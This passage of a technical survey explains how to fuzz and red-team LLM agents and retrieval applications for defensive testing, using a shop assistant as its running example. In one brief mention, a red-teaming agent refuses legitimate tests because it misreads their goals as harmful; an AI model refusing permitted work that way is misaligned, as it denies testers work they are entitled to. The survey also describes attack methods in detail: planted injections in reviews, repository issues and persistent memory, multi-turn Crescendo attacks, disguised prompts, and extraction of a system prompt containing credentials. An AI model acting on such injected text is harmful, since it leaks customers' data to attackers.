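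ChainFuzzer and AgentFuzz may also count faults differently. Thirteen applications appear in both studies, and AgentFuzz found 31 of its 34 vulnerabilities there. ChainFuzzer reports 63 faults that need only one tool, nearly twice AgentFuzz's total. Newer versions of the applications or a better search could explain part of the gap, but nobody has run the two fuzzers side by side.

The shell-command faults, 121 of the 365, also call for caution. The oracle would count a command even if it later failed or ran harmlessly in a sandbox. VIPER-MCP excluded tools whose stated purpose is to run any command, but Wu and colleagues don't mention doing so, and some of their command faults may be features that the developers chose to offer.

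Varying the test data raised the trigger rate from 18 to 89 per cent, but this comparison favours the full method. Wu and colleagues drew its 100 faults from those that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed with variation available, so the sample excluded faults that variation couldn't trigger. A more useful experiment removed variation from the whole campaign, and ChainFuzzer found 132 faults instead of 365. It found 96 without prompt repair and 63 without the search for chains. The last figure equals the number of single-tool faults, so it adds no information beyond the main count.

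Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the test environment. For example, a chain that ends in a web request may show no fault if the network blocks outgoing requests. The paper reports no disclosure to developers and no CVE numbers, and its link to the data is a placeholder, so outsiders can't check the fault count. Liu and colleagues had received at least 23 CVE numbers for the 34 faults AgentFuzz found. The ChainFuzzer experiments show that a fuzzer can find plausible chains and get an agent to follow them reliably, but the 365 reported faults are best read as successful attacks.

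### When a chain leaks data without an attacker

A combination of sound tools can also do harm when everyone is honest. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, describe a user who asks an agent to email the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The agent reads the transaction record and sends the card number and security code as well. They call this data over-exposure and define it as

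D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total.

Here D_total is everything the first tool returned, D_trans is what the agent sent on, D_int is what the user meant to send, and D_nec is what the receiving tool needs to do the task. The backslash means "except". If Anna asks the support assistant to email her neighbour the delivery date of a parcel, and the assistant pastes in her whole order record, her phone number and the price are over-exposed. A test that only checks permissions would pass, because Anna is allowed to see the whole record.

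AgentRaft finds candidate chains much as ChainFuzzer does and writes prompts that name exactly which data the user wants to send. It then records what the agent transmits. Several language models vote on whether each extra field was necessary, guided by privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR.

In test environments derived from 6,675 public tools, 57 per cent of the potential chains over-exposed data, and 65 per cent of the transmitted fields were over-exposed. AgentRaft found 69 per cent of the affected chains with 50 prompts and about 99 per cent with 150, while a random search was still below 20 per cent after 300. These rates depend on the models' votes about what a task requires, which people could reasonably dispute. The shop could avoid much of that dispute by listing the fields each kind of email may contain.

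### Attacks that wait for another session

To test Anna's refund reason, the tester needs two sessions with the same stored data. In the first, the tester acts as a customer and saves the instruction. The tester then ends that session, starts a new conversation as a support agent, and asks a harmless question. The second session should share no conversation history with the first. The tester should reset the environment before and after the pair of sessions, but not between them.

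Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, used this arrangement for 486 test cases on an agent with memory, files and business tools. They divide an attack into four stages: the attacker introduces hostile content, the agent stores it, a later session loads it, and the content changes what the agent does. They measured a success rate for each of the last three stages, and the overall rate is the product:

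success = write rate × load rate × activation rate.

In a simulated online shop, GLM-5.1 stored the content in 37 per cent of attempts. A later session loaded 93 per cent of what it stored, and all of that took effect, so the attack succeeded in about 35 per cent of attempts overall. Llama-3.1-8B stored the content in 96 per cent of attempts, but only 40 per cent of what it later loaded took effect, and its overall success rate was 28 per cent. Although the overall rates are similar, the GLM-5.1 agent needs better protection after content is stored, while the Llama-3.1-8B agent mainly needs stricter control over what it stores.

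Across five models and three kinds of business, 41.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Later sessions always loaded content stored where the agent reads by default, but only about half of the content it had to search for. Planting a false fact worked in 74 per cent of attempts, changing an action in 36 per cent, and changing the agent's preferences in 7 per cent. A tester who tried only to change preferences might therefore conclude that the storage was safe.

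Xie and colleagues also tried four public detectors for harmful or injected prompts. The best detected 15 per cent of the attacks in the first session and 36 per cent in the second. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of hostile instructions that move from a retrieved document into an agent's memory, gives one reason for such failures. Filters on the user's message miss the instruction because it arrives in the document. Even with warnings added to the system prompt, 77.8 per cent of those attacks succeeded.

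How far these rates apply to the shop depends on who shares the stored data. If each customer has a separate memory, Anna can't use hers to affect Boris's session. She might still be able to do so through order records and product reviews, because other people's sessions read them.

### Following data through a rewrite

Even if the tester runs both sessions, the stored text may be hard to recognise in the second, because the model can paraphrase it, just as it can paraphrase a canary. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Mem0, a memory system for agents. On the first day, an agent stores a confidential forecast that a project's revenue will be $84.6 million. On the fourth day, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent includes the forecast in different words. If a tracker keeps no record of the first session, it detects only a normal memory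 lookup followed by a normal report.

The tool NeuroTaint saves a label with each stored item to record its origin, and restores the label when the agent retrieves the item. It then compares the meaning of the stored text with the arguments of the dangerous call. If the text isn't recognisable there, NeuroTaint alters or removes the suspect source and checks whether the agent would still make the call. This check matters for attacks that change which tool the agent uses without passing on any of their own text.

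NeuroTaint found 93.5 per cent of the flows in 400 scenarios, and 92 per cent of its reports were correct. Cai and colleagues wrote the scenarios themselves around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint handles, so it may do less well on other kinds. It also needs full logs, including memory operations and the model's intermediate reasoning, which the shop might not get from an outside provider.

### Fuzzing the document index

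A retrieval store can cause faults even when it contains no hostile content. When the shop edits its returns policy, adds product pages or changes how it splits documents into passages, the assistant may read a different passage. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, tested this by asking the same question before and after changing the retrieval store. The answer should stay the same unless the change alters a relevant fact, in which case it should reflect the new fact or acknowledge the conflict.

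The study defined 11 kinds of change, including typing errors, off-topic sentences, contradictory statements and different passage boundaries. Some changes were applied to the documents before rebuilding the index, and others to the passages after retrieval. The second method takes less work and isolates the model, but it doesn't test the search. Across five collections and 28,500 changed cases, between 4.9 and 10.2 per cent broke the expected relation, depending on the collection and the method. Contradictory statements caused the most failures, up to 27.6 per cent. The two methods mostly found different faults, so a team that changes only the retrieved passages would miss many faults that come from the index.

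Kim and colleagues report that their rule agreed almost perfectly with the reference answers, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of at least 0.927. Much of this agreement follows from the set-up, because they kept only questions that the system had initially answered correctly, so a changed answer was usually wrong. In a real shop, the first answer may already be wrong, and the rule would pass it if it stayed the same. Their system also retrieved only one passage per question by default, which may make it more fragile than one that retrieves ten.

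*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026), by the same researchers, proposes measuring how much of the store a set of tests has retrieved. Choosing questions that retrieve new parts of the store reached half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times faster than choosing at random. For the shop, this measure could show that 1,200 sessions had all drawn on the same few policy pages.

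*RAG-TESTER* (2026) generates both the documents and the questions. In 72,000 runs it flagged 21,633 failures, 6.6 per cent more than a baseline method. Only 80.6 per cent of its flags were correct, so the lead is weak evidence that it finds more real failures. The clearer result is that real PDFs exposed substantially more failures than generated documents, so the shop should test with its own files.

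### Fuzzing an agent's memory

Memory can fail in similar ways. U-Fuzz, the fuzzer from *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, changes either the question or a copy of the memory. It keeps a test for further mutation if the test retrieves a record that no earlier test reached, or a new combination of known records. The table gives the average number of distinct failures in 8,000 runs on four memory systems.

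| Memory system | Random changes | Guided only by new records | U-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 12.7 | 27.7 | 45.3 |
| A-Mem | 21.7 | 31.3 | 73.3 |
| Graphiti | 18.7 | 30.3 | 62.0 |
| MemOS | 15.0 | 30.0 | 53.7 |

On Graphiti, U-Fuzz and the method guided only by new records each reached slightly under half of the stored records, but U-Fuzz found twice as many failures. Retrieving a record once shows little about whether the agent will use it correctly after a rewording or an update. Changing the memory was more productive than changing the question on Graphiti, but the reverse was true on the other three systems, so a tester should try both.

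Some of these failures would not affect a user. After an update, U-Fuzz records a failure if the old record ranks above the new one, even if the agent gives the right answer. In the shop, an old delivery address that ranks first is still worth fixing, since the agent might use it if the wording or the model changed.

In tests with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, U-Fuzz also found more failures than simpler methods when it had access only to the final answers. But without the retrieved records, the tester can't tell whether the memory system returned the wrong address or the model didn't use the right one.

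## How is an application tested without access to its code?

Tests of tool chains and stored data rely on source code or detailed logs, which many testers don't have. If the shop had bought its support assistant from another company, its testers could log in, send messages and read the answers, and the vendor might also give them a log of tool calls. This black-box testing gives testers much the same view as an outside attacker. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming*, a guide from the makers of a testing tool, recommends it to most developers because they usually can't see inside the model they build on.

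The guide separates faults of the model from faults that appear only when the model is part of a larger application. If a model can be prompted to write hateful text, every product that uses it has that weakness. An assistant that shows Anna another customer's address, refunds an order she never placed or obeys an instruction in a product review has a fault that the shop or its vendor can repair. Many black-box tools look for both sorts of fault and report one success rate, so the shop may learn little about its own application from a high rate.

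### The parts of a black-box tool

Four well-known tools share much the same design: garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo and Salesforce's fuzzai. The names differ, but the parts do similar jobs.

| Part | Job in a test of the support assistant | Names in the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Target connector | Sends a message with Anna's session token and extracts the reply | Provider (Promptfoo), model (fuzzai) |
| Generator | Writes a request for something Anna may not have | Probe (garak), plugin (Promptfoo) |
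| Transformer | Rewords, translates or disguises the request | Converter (PyRIT), strategy (Promptfoo), mutator (fuzzai) |
| Scorer | Decides whether the reply shows a failure | Detector (garak), scorer (PyRIT), judge (fuzzai) |
| Report | Collects the failures with their evidence | Web interface (Promptfoo), analysis module (fuzzai) |

*AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (Help Net Security, May 2026) describes Promptfoo, NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT as open source. The parts of Salesforce's internal fuzzai can also be used separately. Without a target, its mutators and a check on their output produce synthetic data. With judges alone, fuzzai labels replies already collected.

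A bad connector can spoil a fuzzing campaign. For a master's thesis at the University of Washington, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar (2026) built a connector that works with any web interface. The tester enters the application's address, a token, the location of the reply text in the returned JSON, and the rate at which to send messages. If the connector sends messages faster than the application accepts them, some come back as errors. A fuzzer that learns from replies will score those errors as failed attacks and may then discard messages that were working.

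*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, by the security company NVISO, demonstrates one of these tools on an application much like the shop's. NVISO built a deliberately vulnerable chatbot with three tools, for weather, document retrieval and email. An administrator may use all three, and an ordinary user only the weather tool. The application writes the user's role and permissions into the prompt and relies on the model to respect them, without any checks in code.

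NVISO used Promptfoo to generate requests for forbidden documents and functions, and a grading model marked 93.33 per cent of the tests as passed. A manual review found a failure that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66 per cent. These percentages are consistent with 15 tests and two failures after the review. NVISO then turned on a strategy that rewrites an attack until it works or the attempts run out, and the pass rate fell to 73.3 per cent, or four failures if the number of tests was the same. The two additional failures could be due to chance.

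The passes are more worrying than the failures because they can hide a missing access check. In the first run, the chatbot had no access check but still passed 13 of 15 tests. A tester who saw only that score might conclude that the check worked and needed some tightening, but the run measured only how well the model resisted persuasion.

One of the failures is ambiguous too. The user asked for a spreadsheet of airline rates, and the reply presented general office procedures as the file's contents. The retrieval tool returns made-up data in this lab, so the text may have come from the tool, or the model may have invented it without calling the tool. The grader counted the test as a failure because the reply stated that the file had been fetched. A tool log would show whether the model called the tool.

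### A fixed library

The simplest way to choose inputs is to prepare a file of hostile messages and send all of them, whatever the application replies. A fixed library like this needs one request per message, or more if the tester repeats messages. Because the messages stay the same, the tester can compare results between releases.

Jannawar assembled 279 prompts from hacking competitions, an industry red-teaming contest and published research, and tested them on three versions of a purpose-built chatbot running on a local model. The first had only basic safety instructions. The second had a longer system prompt with explicit instructions to resist injection. The third added a document search over open and restricted files.

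The thesis reports that 39.8 per cent of the prompts exposed a failure in the first version and 13.6 per cent in the second. Both figures are too low, because Jannawar divided by all 279 prompts, including 82 written for document search, which neither version had. Of the other 197 prompts, 60 asked for harmful, off-topic or false text, and 137 tried to override the chatbot's instructions or extract confidential information. Of those 137, 83 succeeded or possibly succeeded on the first version (61 per cent) and 28 on the second (20 per cent). In one case the chatbot recited its whole system prompt, including an administrator's password and database credentials.

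Sauter expects stock attacks to fail against an application with a narrow purpose. These results suggest that a library of them is still worth running, at least against an application that nobody has attacked before. Running one takes little effort, and a stock prompt can be enough to make a chatbot reveal a password.

Jannawar also argues, on thin evidence, that disguised prompts got around the stronger instructions better than plain ones. Of 25 plain injection prompts, 18 worked on the first version and 8 on the second. Of 25 disguised prompts, 17 worked on the first and 9 on the second, so the two kinds differed by only one prompt on each version.

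For the third version, Jannawar planted ten canaries in restricted personnel, financial and executive documents, and four of them appeared in replies. An earlier set of ten targeted queries had succeeded four times. After refinement, a second set of ten succeeded seven times. The sets are small. A guided search automates this refinement, which a fixed library leaves out.

### Search guided by scores

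A guided search sends a batch of messages, scores each reply, and rewrites the messages whose replies scored best. Each score is a number, sometimes with a breakdown. The search needs requests to the application and usually a call to a second model for each rewrite.

In Jannawar's version, a batch has 20 messages, and GPT-4o rewrites the best ones with instructions to improve whatever scored worst. The score is

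F = 0.30R + 0.25L + 0.20C + 0.10N + 0.10T + 0.05W,

where each letter stands for a value from 0 to 1. *R* is high if the reply contains no refusal phrases, *L* if it contains text that looks like a leak, and *C* if it appears to carry out the hostile instruction. *N* rewards replies unlike earlier ones, *T* rewards matches with patterns the tester supplied, and *W* rewards length. Simple text rules compute all six, which is much faster than asking a model to judge every reply.

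The search reports a breakthrough when a reply scores 0.85 or higher. A fluent, obedient reply that leaks nothing can score at most 0.75, so every breakthrough contains some sign of a leak. But the rules look for text that resembles a password or key, and they match invented ones as well as real ones, so a tester still has to check the breakthrough against the real data.

The search reached a breakthrough on the three versions in the third, fifth and fourth generations, after at most 60, 100 and 80 messages. Jannawar concludes that the search breaks targets that withstand the whole fixed library, but the published results don't show this, because the library had already found failures in all three versions. The thesis mentions other targets that resisted every prompt but doesn't give their results. It also reports only one search per version, which is too few to estimate how often the search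 would succeed.

CrowdStrike's *Exposing the Blind Spots* (2025) describes a prototype that chooses among methods for disguising a message, favoring those that have worked before. A judge model, a set of rules and a trained classifier each assess every reply, and the prototype uses their results to choose later methods.

The company reports that the refusal score fell from 0.971 to 0.875 with a method that alters capital letters, and to 0.681 with one that replaces letters with similar-looking numbers. These are a vendor's internal results, and the post doesn't give the number of prompts tested. They compare two ways of disguising a prompt, so they don't show what the feedback added. A missing refusal also isn't necessarily an application failure. The support assistant could answer a request for Boris's address with a paragraph about delivery times, which neither refuses the request nor leaks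 the address.

### An attacker that plans several turns

In the third approach, an adversarial model pursues a goal through conversation, reading each full reply before it writes the next message. In Crescendo, a widely used method of this kind, the model opens with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the goal. This helps when testing an application because the model can use information from the replies. For example, if the assistant explains that it can discuss only orders on the customer's account, the next message can ask how an order gets added to an account.

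Each turn of a planned conversation requires at least two model calls, one for the attacker and one or more for the application, and often another for a judge. These conversations are also hard to repeat exactly, since a different reply in the second turn changes the rest of the conversation.

In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), who work for the security company Dreadnode, describe a system that also automates the choice of attacks. A person describes the aim in ordinary language, and an agent picks the attack methods, disguises and scorers, then runs the attacks. The system carried out 674 attacks, with 7,727 trials, in about three hours. Crescendo needed an average of 9.4 trials per goal, while Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a guided search that tries several rewrites and drops the weak ones, needed 25.4.

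The target was Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, with no application around it. The run shows how many attacks one person can now launch in an afternoon, but it did not test for leaked records or unauthorised tool calls, because the 68 goals concerned harmful or biased text.

The headline rate of 85 per cent is too high, even as a result about a model. It matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, but Dheekonda and colleagues list 401 full successes, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals, so only 421 attacks, or 62 per cent, worked even in part. The other 152 findings must have been refusals, and they also rated exactly 152 findings as low in severity.

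They present the three hours as a replacement for weeks of manual work, but they didn't compare the agent with expert testers, and they write that a full assessment would take days. Help Net Security adds that the agent sometimes refuses to set up a legitimate test because its underlying model misclassifies the goal as harmful. VIPER-MCP had the same problem when it used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write attacks. A team that uses such an agent should check how many of the planned attacks actually ran.

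### Fuzzing what the application reads

All these methods put the hostile text into the user's message. To test for indirect prompt injection, the fuzzer has to keep the user's message harmless and change something else. CrowdStrike recounts a demonstration by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner against GitHub's MCP server. A user asked an agent to look at the open issues in a public code repository. One issue contained instructions to gather information about the author from all their repositories. The agent followed them and published details of the private repositories.

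*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a black-box fuzzer for such attacks. The fuzzer starts with templates that have blanks for the user's task and the attacker's goal. It fills in a template, puts the text where the agent will read it, and runs the agent on an innocent request. Then it checks the agent's environment for the attack's effect, for example by looking in the attacker's inbox for the stolen data.

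That check returns only yes or no, and at first nearly every answer may be no, which leaves nothing to guide a search. AgentVigil therefore tries each text on many combinations of task and goal and scores it by the share that succeed. It adds a bonus if the text works on a combination where every earlier text failed. A small model then shortens, expands or rephrases a promising text, writes a similar one, or merges two.

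To decide which text to develop, AgentVigil uses a rule called UCB1, which in general form is

priority = s + c√(ln N / n).

Here *s* is the text's score, *n* is how often the fuzzer has chosen it, *N* is the total number of choices, and *c* sets how much the rule favours texts the fuzzer has rarely chosen. If *c* is 1 and the fuzzer has made nine choices, a text with a score of 0.6 that it has chosen eight times gets 0.6 + 0.52 = 1.12. A text with a score of 0.4 that it has chosen once gets 0.4 + 1.48 = 1.88, so the fuzzer tries the lower-scoring text next.

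Wang and colleagues tested AgentVigil on two public benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates personal assistants with tools such as email and a calendar, and VWA-adv tests agents that browse websites.

| Benchmark and model | Benchmark's own attacks | AgentVigil's starting templates | After fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

The fuzzer nearly doubled the success rate, as the paper claims, but much of the gain came before any fuzzing. On AgentDojo, better templates account for 25 of the 33 percentage points gained. Good seeds were similarly important for AgentFuzz.

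The texts didn't always carry over to other models. On AgentDojo, those developed against o3-mini succeeded on 3 per cent of the tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the benchmark's own handwritten attacks succeeded on 12 per cent. With GPT-4o, both succeeded on 22 per cent. On VWA-adv, texts developed against GPT-4o reached 67 per cent with an early Gemini 2 Flash, but with Claude they again did worse than the handwritten ones. The mismatch between models matters more than the percentages, which are a poor guide to a current assistant because all of these models are old. The shop should fuzz with the model it intends to release, fuzz again when it changes models, and keep some simple attacks in the set.

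Defences made AgentVigil's attacks less successful but did not stop them. With o3-mini, repeating the user's request after every tool call cut the success rate from 71 to 12 per cent, a detector for injected text cut it to 25, and marking tool results with special delimiters cut it to 49. The fuzzer had developed its attacks with these defences off, so an attacker who developed them with the defences on might succeed more often.

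Wang and colleagues also set up a local copy of a shopping site and planted a review from an ordinary customer account. When a user asked the agent to find a screen protector and list the reviewers who mentioned fingerprints, the agent read the review and then went to a web address the attacker had chosen. The shop's kettle review uses the same attack.

If the vendor shares a tool log, the shop can also use the sequence of tool calls to guide the search, as the 2026 fuzzer VeriGrey does. An assistant that reads the review and starts to write an email is closer to a failure than one that only describes the kettle, even if neither sends one.

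### Trying to get Boris's order

Suppose the testers have a copy of the support assistant but not its source code. The canary is again the invented street name in Boris's delivery address, here on order 4418. Every session runs under Anna's account. If the canary appears in any session, the assistant has failed the test, and no model has to judge the reply.

First the tester logs in as Boris and asks where his order is going. If the assistant won't tell Boris either, its failure to tell Anna doesn't show that it protects his data from other customers, and the tester should put the canary in a field that the assistant does reveal to the order's owner. The canary also has to stay out of the attack messages, because an adversarial model that knows the street's name might mention it and the assistant might repeat it.

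The fixed library has 40 messages. In some, Anna asks for the address outright. In others, she claims to be Boris on a new phone, poses as a support agent, or asks for a delivery confirmation for order 4418 to be sent to her email address.

The guided search needs more than the canary, which gives only the same yes-or-no signal that AgentVigil had to work around. The tester could give a reply no points for a plain refusal, one for confirming that the order exists, and two for revealing its status. With a tool log, the tester can add points when the assistant runs the order lookup with the number 4418.

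The planned conversations last six turns. The adversarial model might start with Anna's own order, then say she may have mixed up two order numbers and ask the assistant to compare the delivery details.

If each customer message takes three model calls to answer, as in the earlier traffic plan, the costs are as follows.

| Choice of messages | Plan | Messages sent | Calls to answer them | Calls to write them |
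|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | 40 messages, five runs each | 200 | 600 | 0 |
| Guided search | 20 messages, then four rounds of 20 rewrites | 100 | 300 | 80 |
| Planned conversations | 30 conversations of six turns | 180 | 540 | 180 |

The fixed library would run first, because a failure there makes the rest less urgent. For a small application like this, the whole test needs 1,700 model calls. Promptfoo estimates that a single campaign costs between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending mostly on the attack strategies.

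After each session, the test program searches the replies, the outgoing emails and any tool log for the street's name. Some attacks try to make the assistant answer in code or put a space between the letters, so the program should reverse these changes before it searches. If the name appears in a reply or an email to Anna, Boris's address has leaked. If it appears only in the tool log, the lookup returned his record to the model during Anna's session. This also counts as a failure, because Anna would have seen the address if the model had repeated it.

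A clean result is harder to interpret, because the model may have refused Anna's requests without calling the lookup, which would leave the tool's own authorisation check untested. A tester who has the tool log can count how many of the 480 messages led to a lookup of order 4418. If no log is available, the shop should ask the vendor to call the lookup directly under Anna's account and show what it returns.

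## How does a tester decide that a test has failed?

A crash is easy to detect because the program stops, but a wrongly authorised refund looks like a success. If the support assistant refunds Boris's order 4418 at Anna's request, nothing in the confirmation she receives shows that the order wasn't hers.

Generating an input is often much easier than working out whether the program handled it correctly. This difficulty is called the oracle problem, and the UNIX study avoided it by counting only crashes and hangs.

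*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to agents, notes that studies differ in what they count as a successful attack, which may be forbidden text, the choice of a malicious tool, a disclosure, or a change in an outside system. It recommends separating attacks that change the model's response from those that change the agent's plan or action and those that cause a verifiable change outside the agent. With the planted kettle review, the assistant might repeat the attacker's address in its answer, decide to email that address, or send Anna's orders there.

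### Six oracles, strongest first

| Oracle | Example of a failure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Observed effect | Anna's orders arrive at the attacker's address on the test network | A blocked connection can hide the fault |
| Payload reaching a sink | SQL from a chat message is part of the query the lookup runs | The command may fail or do no harm |
| Canary in the output | Boris's invented street name appears in Anna's chat | The model may paraphrase or translate the canary |
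| Broken rule | The shop refunds €50 on a €38 order | The rule may be incomplete |
| Difference between roles | Boris replays Anna's refund request and gets the same result as she did | Some requests should work for everyone |
| Model's judgement | A judge model decides that a reply reveals private data | The judge may misread the reply |

The order reflects how much a tester must assume to infer the fault from the evidence. If Anna's orders arrive at the attacker's address, every step of the attack worked. AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks used to test AgentVigil, uses this kind of oracle. According to *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), AgentDojo computes its verdict from the true state of the simulated environment instead of asking another model. The paper argues that a yes-or-no verdict still hides how serious an effect was, so the tester should also record what changed.

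A payload that reaches a sink shows that the attacker controls the input to a dangerous operation, but not that any damage followed. AgentFuzz relies on this evidence, while VIPER-MCP's large scan also required a visible effect. A canary, such as an invented street name, is strong evidence of a leak because it is very unlikely to appear by chance, but it can't detect failures that don't involve a leak, such as a wrong refund.

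Testers need to know the business to write rules and to compare roles. A rule against refunds above the order value has to cover the total refunded, because a program that checks each refund separately would accept two refunds of €38 on the same €38 order. Comparing the answers given to users with different roles takes less preparation but gives weaker evidence, since some answers, such as those about the returns policy, should be the same across roles.

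In practice, testers combine oracles. The database can show that €50 left the shop's account, but a tester needs the rule to know that the payment was wrong. Command injection is simpler to judge because no customer's text should ever run as a command.

### Runs that test nothing

Some runs are neither passes nor failures. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, examined Agent Security Bench, which runs an agent on 400 attack cases and records whether each attack succeeded. When the model server rejected every request, the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0 per cent, which is a perfect score, even though the agent never ran.

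They also tested defences that add text to the prompt. Where a defence clearly lowered the attack success rate, between 35 and 69 per cent of the attacks it stopped ended without any tool calls. The agent may have resisted those attacks or just stopped doing its task. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that a defence that refuses broadly can make an agent seem secure.

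The shop should mark a run as inconclusive if the model call failed or the assistant never read the planted review. It should also send ordinary requests with each defence switched on.

### How often do model judges err?

Exact checks can miss some failures, such as a reply that promises a refund the policy doesn't allow, or one that hints at what Boris bought without naming him. Testers often use a judge model to evaluate such replies.

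*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 replies from two older models under attack. A human annotator had found 48 successful attacks among the replies. The table shows three of the eight evaluators.

| Evaluator | Successes missed | False alarms | Share of flags that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no answer | 9 | 8 | 83% |
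| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| OpenAI's Moderation service | 35 | 45 | 22% |

Most of the Moderation service's false alarms were refusals, mainly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Another 23 of its errors were misses due to misinformation, for which it has no category. These figures are based on one annotator's labels and concern harmful text, so they are only a rough guide to how well a judge would recognise a leaked address.

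The choice of evaluator could reverse a comparison between two models. According to the annotator, the attack succeeded on 4.2 per cent of one model's replies and 5.0 per cent of the other's, a difference too small to separate them. The rates were 3.5 and 7.7 per cent according to the Moderation service, but 4.4 and 1.9 per cent according to another classifier. The success rate also depended on the scoring cutoff. When a judge rated harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 per cent if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3 per cent if only 5s did.

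Black-box scanners have the same weakness. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compared garak's default detectors, which mostly match text patterns, with a judge model. The two disagreed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories. In those 22 categories, the default detectors were right 72 per cent of the time and the judge model 89 per cent. Both accuracy figures are approximate because the reference labels came from another model, which had matched a human on 93 per cent of 200 samples.

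However, replacing every text rule with a judge would have been a mistake, because the defaults did better in four categories. In the one that tests whether a model repeats text from its training data, the defaults scored 88 per cent and the judge scored 79. Exact matching works well for checking whether a particular piece of text has appeared, which is also why canaries are useful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four safety judges did little better than chance. But the set included only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. The result therefore shows how the judges perform on hard cases, not their usual error rate.

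Best-of-N, one of the attacks tested in the paper, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. With so many attempts, it can easily find a harmless reply that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. A fuzzer guided by a judge's scores can drift toward the judge's mistakes in the same way, so the tester should confirm its findings with a different oracle. A vote among several judges may not help, because on some requests almost all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

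Judges seem to do better when they can read what an agent did. In *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, a judge read the task, log, final response and generated files for 100 runs. It agreed with human reviewers on 96, with four false alarms and no misses. The published Cohen's kappa of 0.911 implies that either 32 or 64 of the runs were real successes. The judge therefore raised false alarms on 6 or 11 per cent of the runs that were not successes, compared with an overall error rate of 4 per cent.

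The order of the evidence can also change a judge model's verdict. Bounite and Iklassov asked seven judge models whether to allow 98 proposed tool calls, then asked again with the same evidence in a different order. Six of the judges changed their decision on 17 to 91 per cent of the calls. Requiring agreement across three orders cut contradictory decisions to at most 2 per cent, but it tripled the cost and left 5 to 65 per cent of the calls undecided, depending on the judge.

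### Why most flags can be false

Suppose that 1 per cent of the support assistant's responses are real failures. A judge catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 responses, 100 are failures and the judge flags 90 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 good responses. The share of flags that are real is

90 / (90 + 495) = 15 per cent.

This judge classifies about 95 per cent of responses correctly, but more than five in six of its flags are wrong. A judge that never flagged anything would be correct 99 per cent of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge when failures are rare.

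The figures in this example are not especially pessimistic. The best evaluator tested by Wan and colleagues caught 81 per cent of the successes and wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of the rest. If only 1 per cent of cases were real failures, about half of the flags from an evaluator with those error rates would be false. The *SynChain* judge missed nothing, but at the same failure rate about 85 per cent of its flags would be false, even if its false alarm rate is only 6 per cent.

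False alarms also make repairs look ineffective. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the reported failure rate as

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of failures the judge catches, and FPR is the share of good responses it wrongly flags. In the shop's case, this gives 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 5.9 per cent. If the developers then fixed every fault, the reported rate would fall only to 5.0 per cent.

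The remedy is to use the judge as a filter, so that the tester examines 585 flagged responses instead of 10,000, preferably with one of the stronger oracles. The 10 failures that the judge missed would still be among the unflagged responses, so it also makes sense to check a random sample of those.

### The sweep of 19,000 MCP servers

Models that search source code for faults produce many false alarms too. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, describe a sweep by the security company Trend Micro of more than 19,000 public repositories of MCP servers. An agent running on Google's Gemini read the code and flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass with the same model and more critical instructions kept just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. They reviewed those by hand and found 93 exploitable:

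93 / 2,287 = 4.1 per cent.

The article describes a manual review of AI-flagged code and doesn't report that anyone carried out the attacks, so some of the 93 might fail on a running server. But nobody checked the 1,849 candidates that the last agent had discarded, so the true share could be higher. The researchers didn't count missing authentication as a vulnerability, because most MCP servers don't have any.

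Oliveira and Fiser also apply the 4.1 per cent to all 19,000 repositories and estimate that about 770 are exploitable. That calculation doesn't work, because 4.1 per cent is a share of flagged vulnerabilities, and one repository can have several or none. Applying the percentage to the 15,000 flags that remained after the second pass gives roughly 610 vulnerabilities.

The sweep is good evidence that someone should confirm AI-flagged faults before reporting them. It is only indirect evidence for confirming them by execution, which it didn't include. VIPER-MCP is better evidence for that, because it reported only faults it had triggered and raised no false alarms on 130 safe servers.

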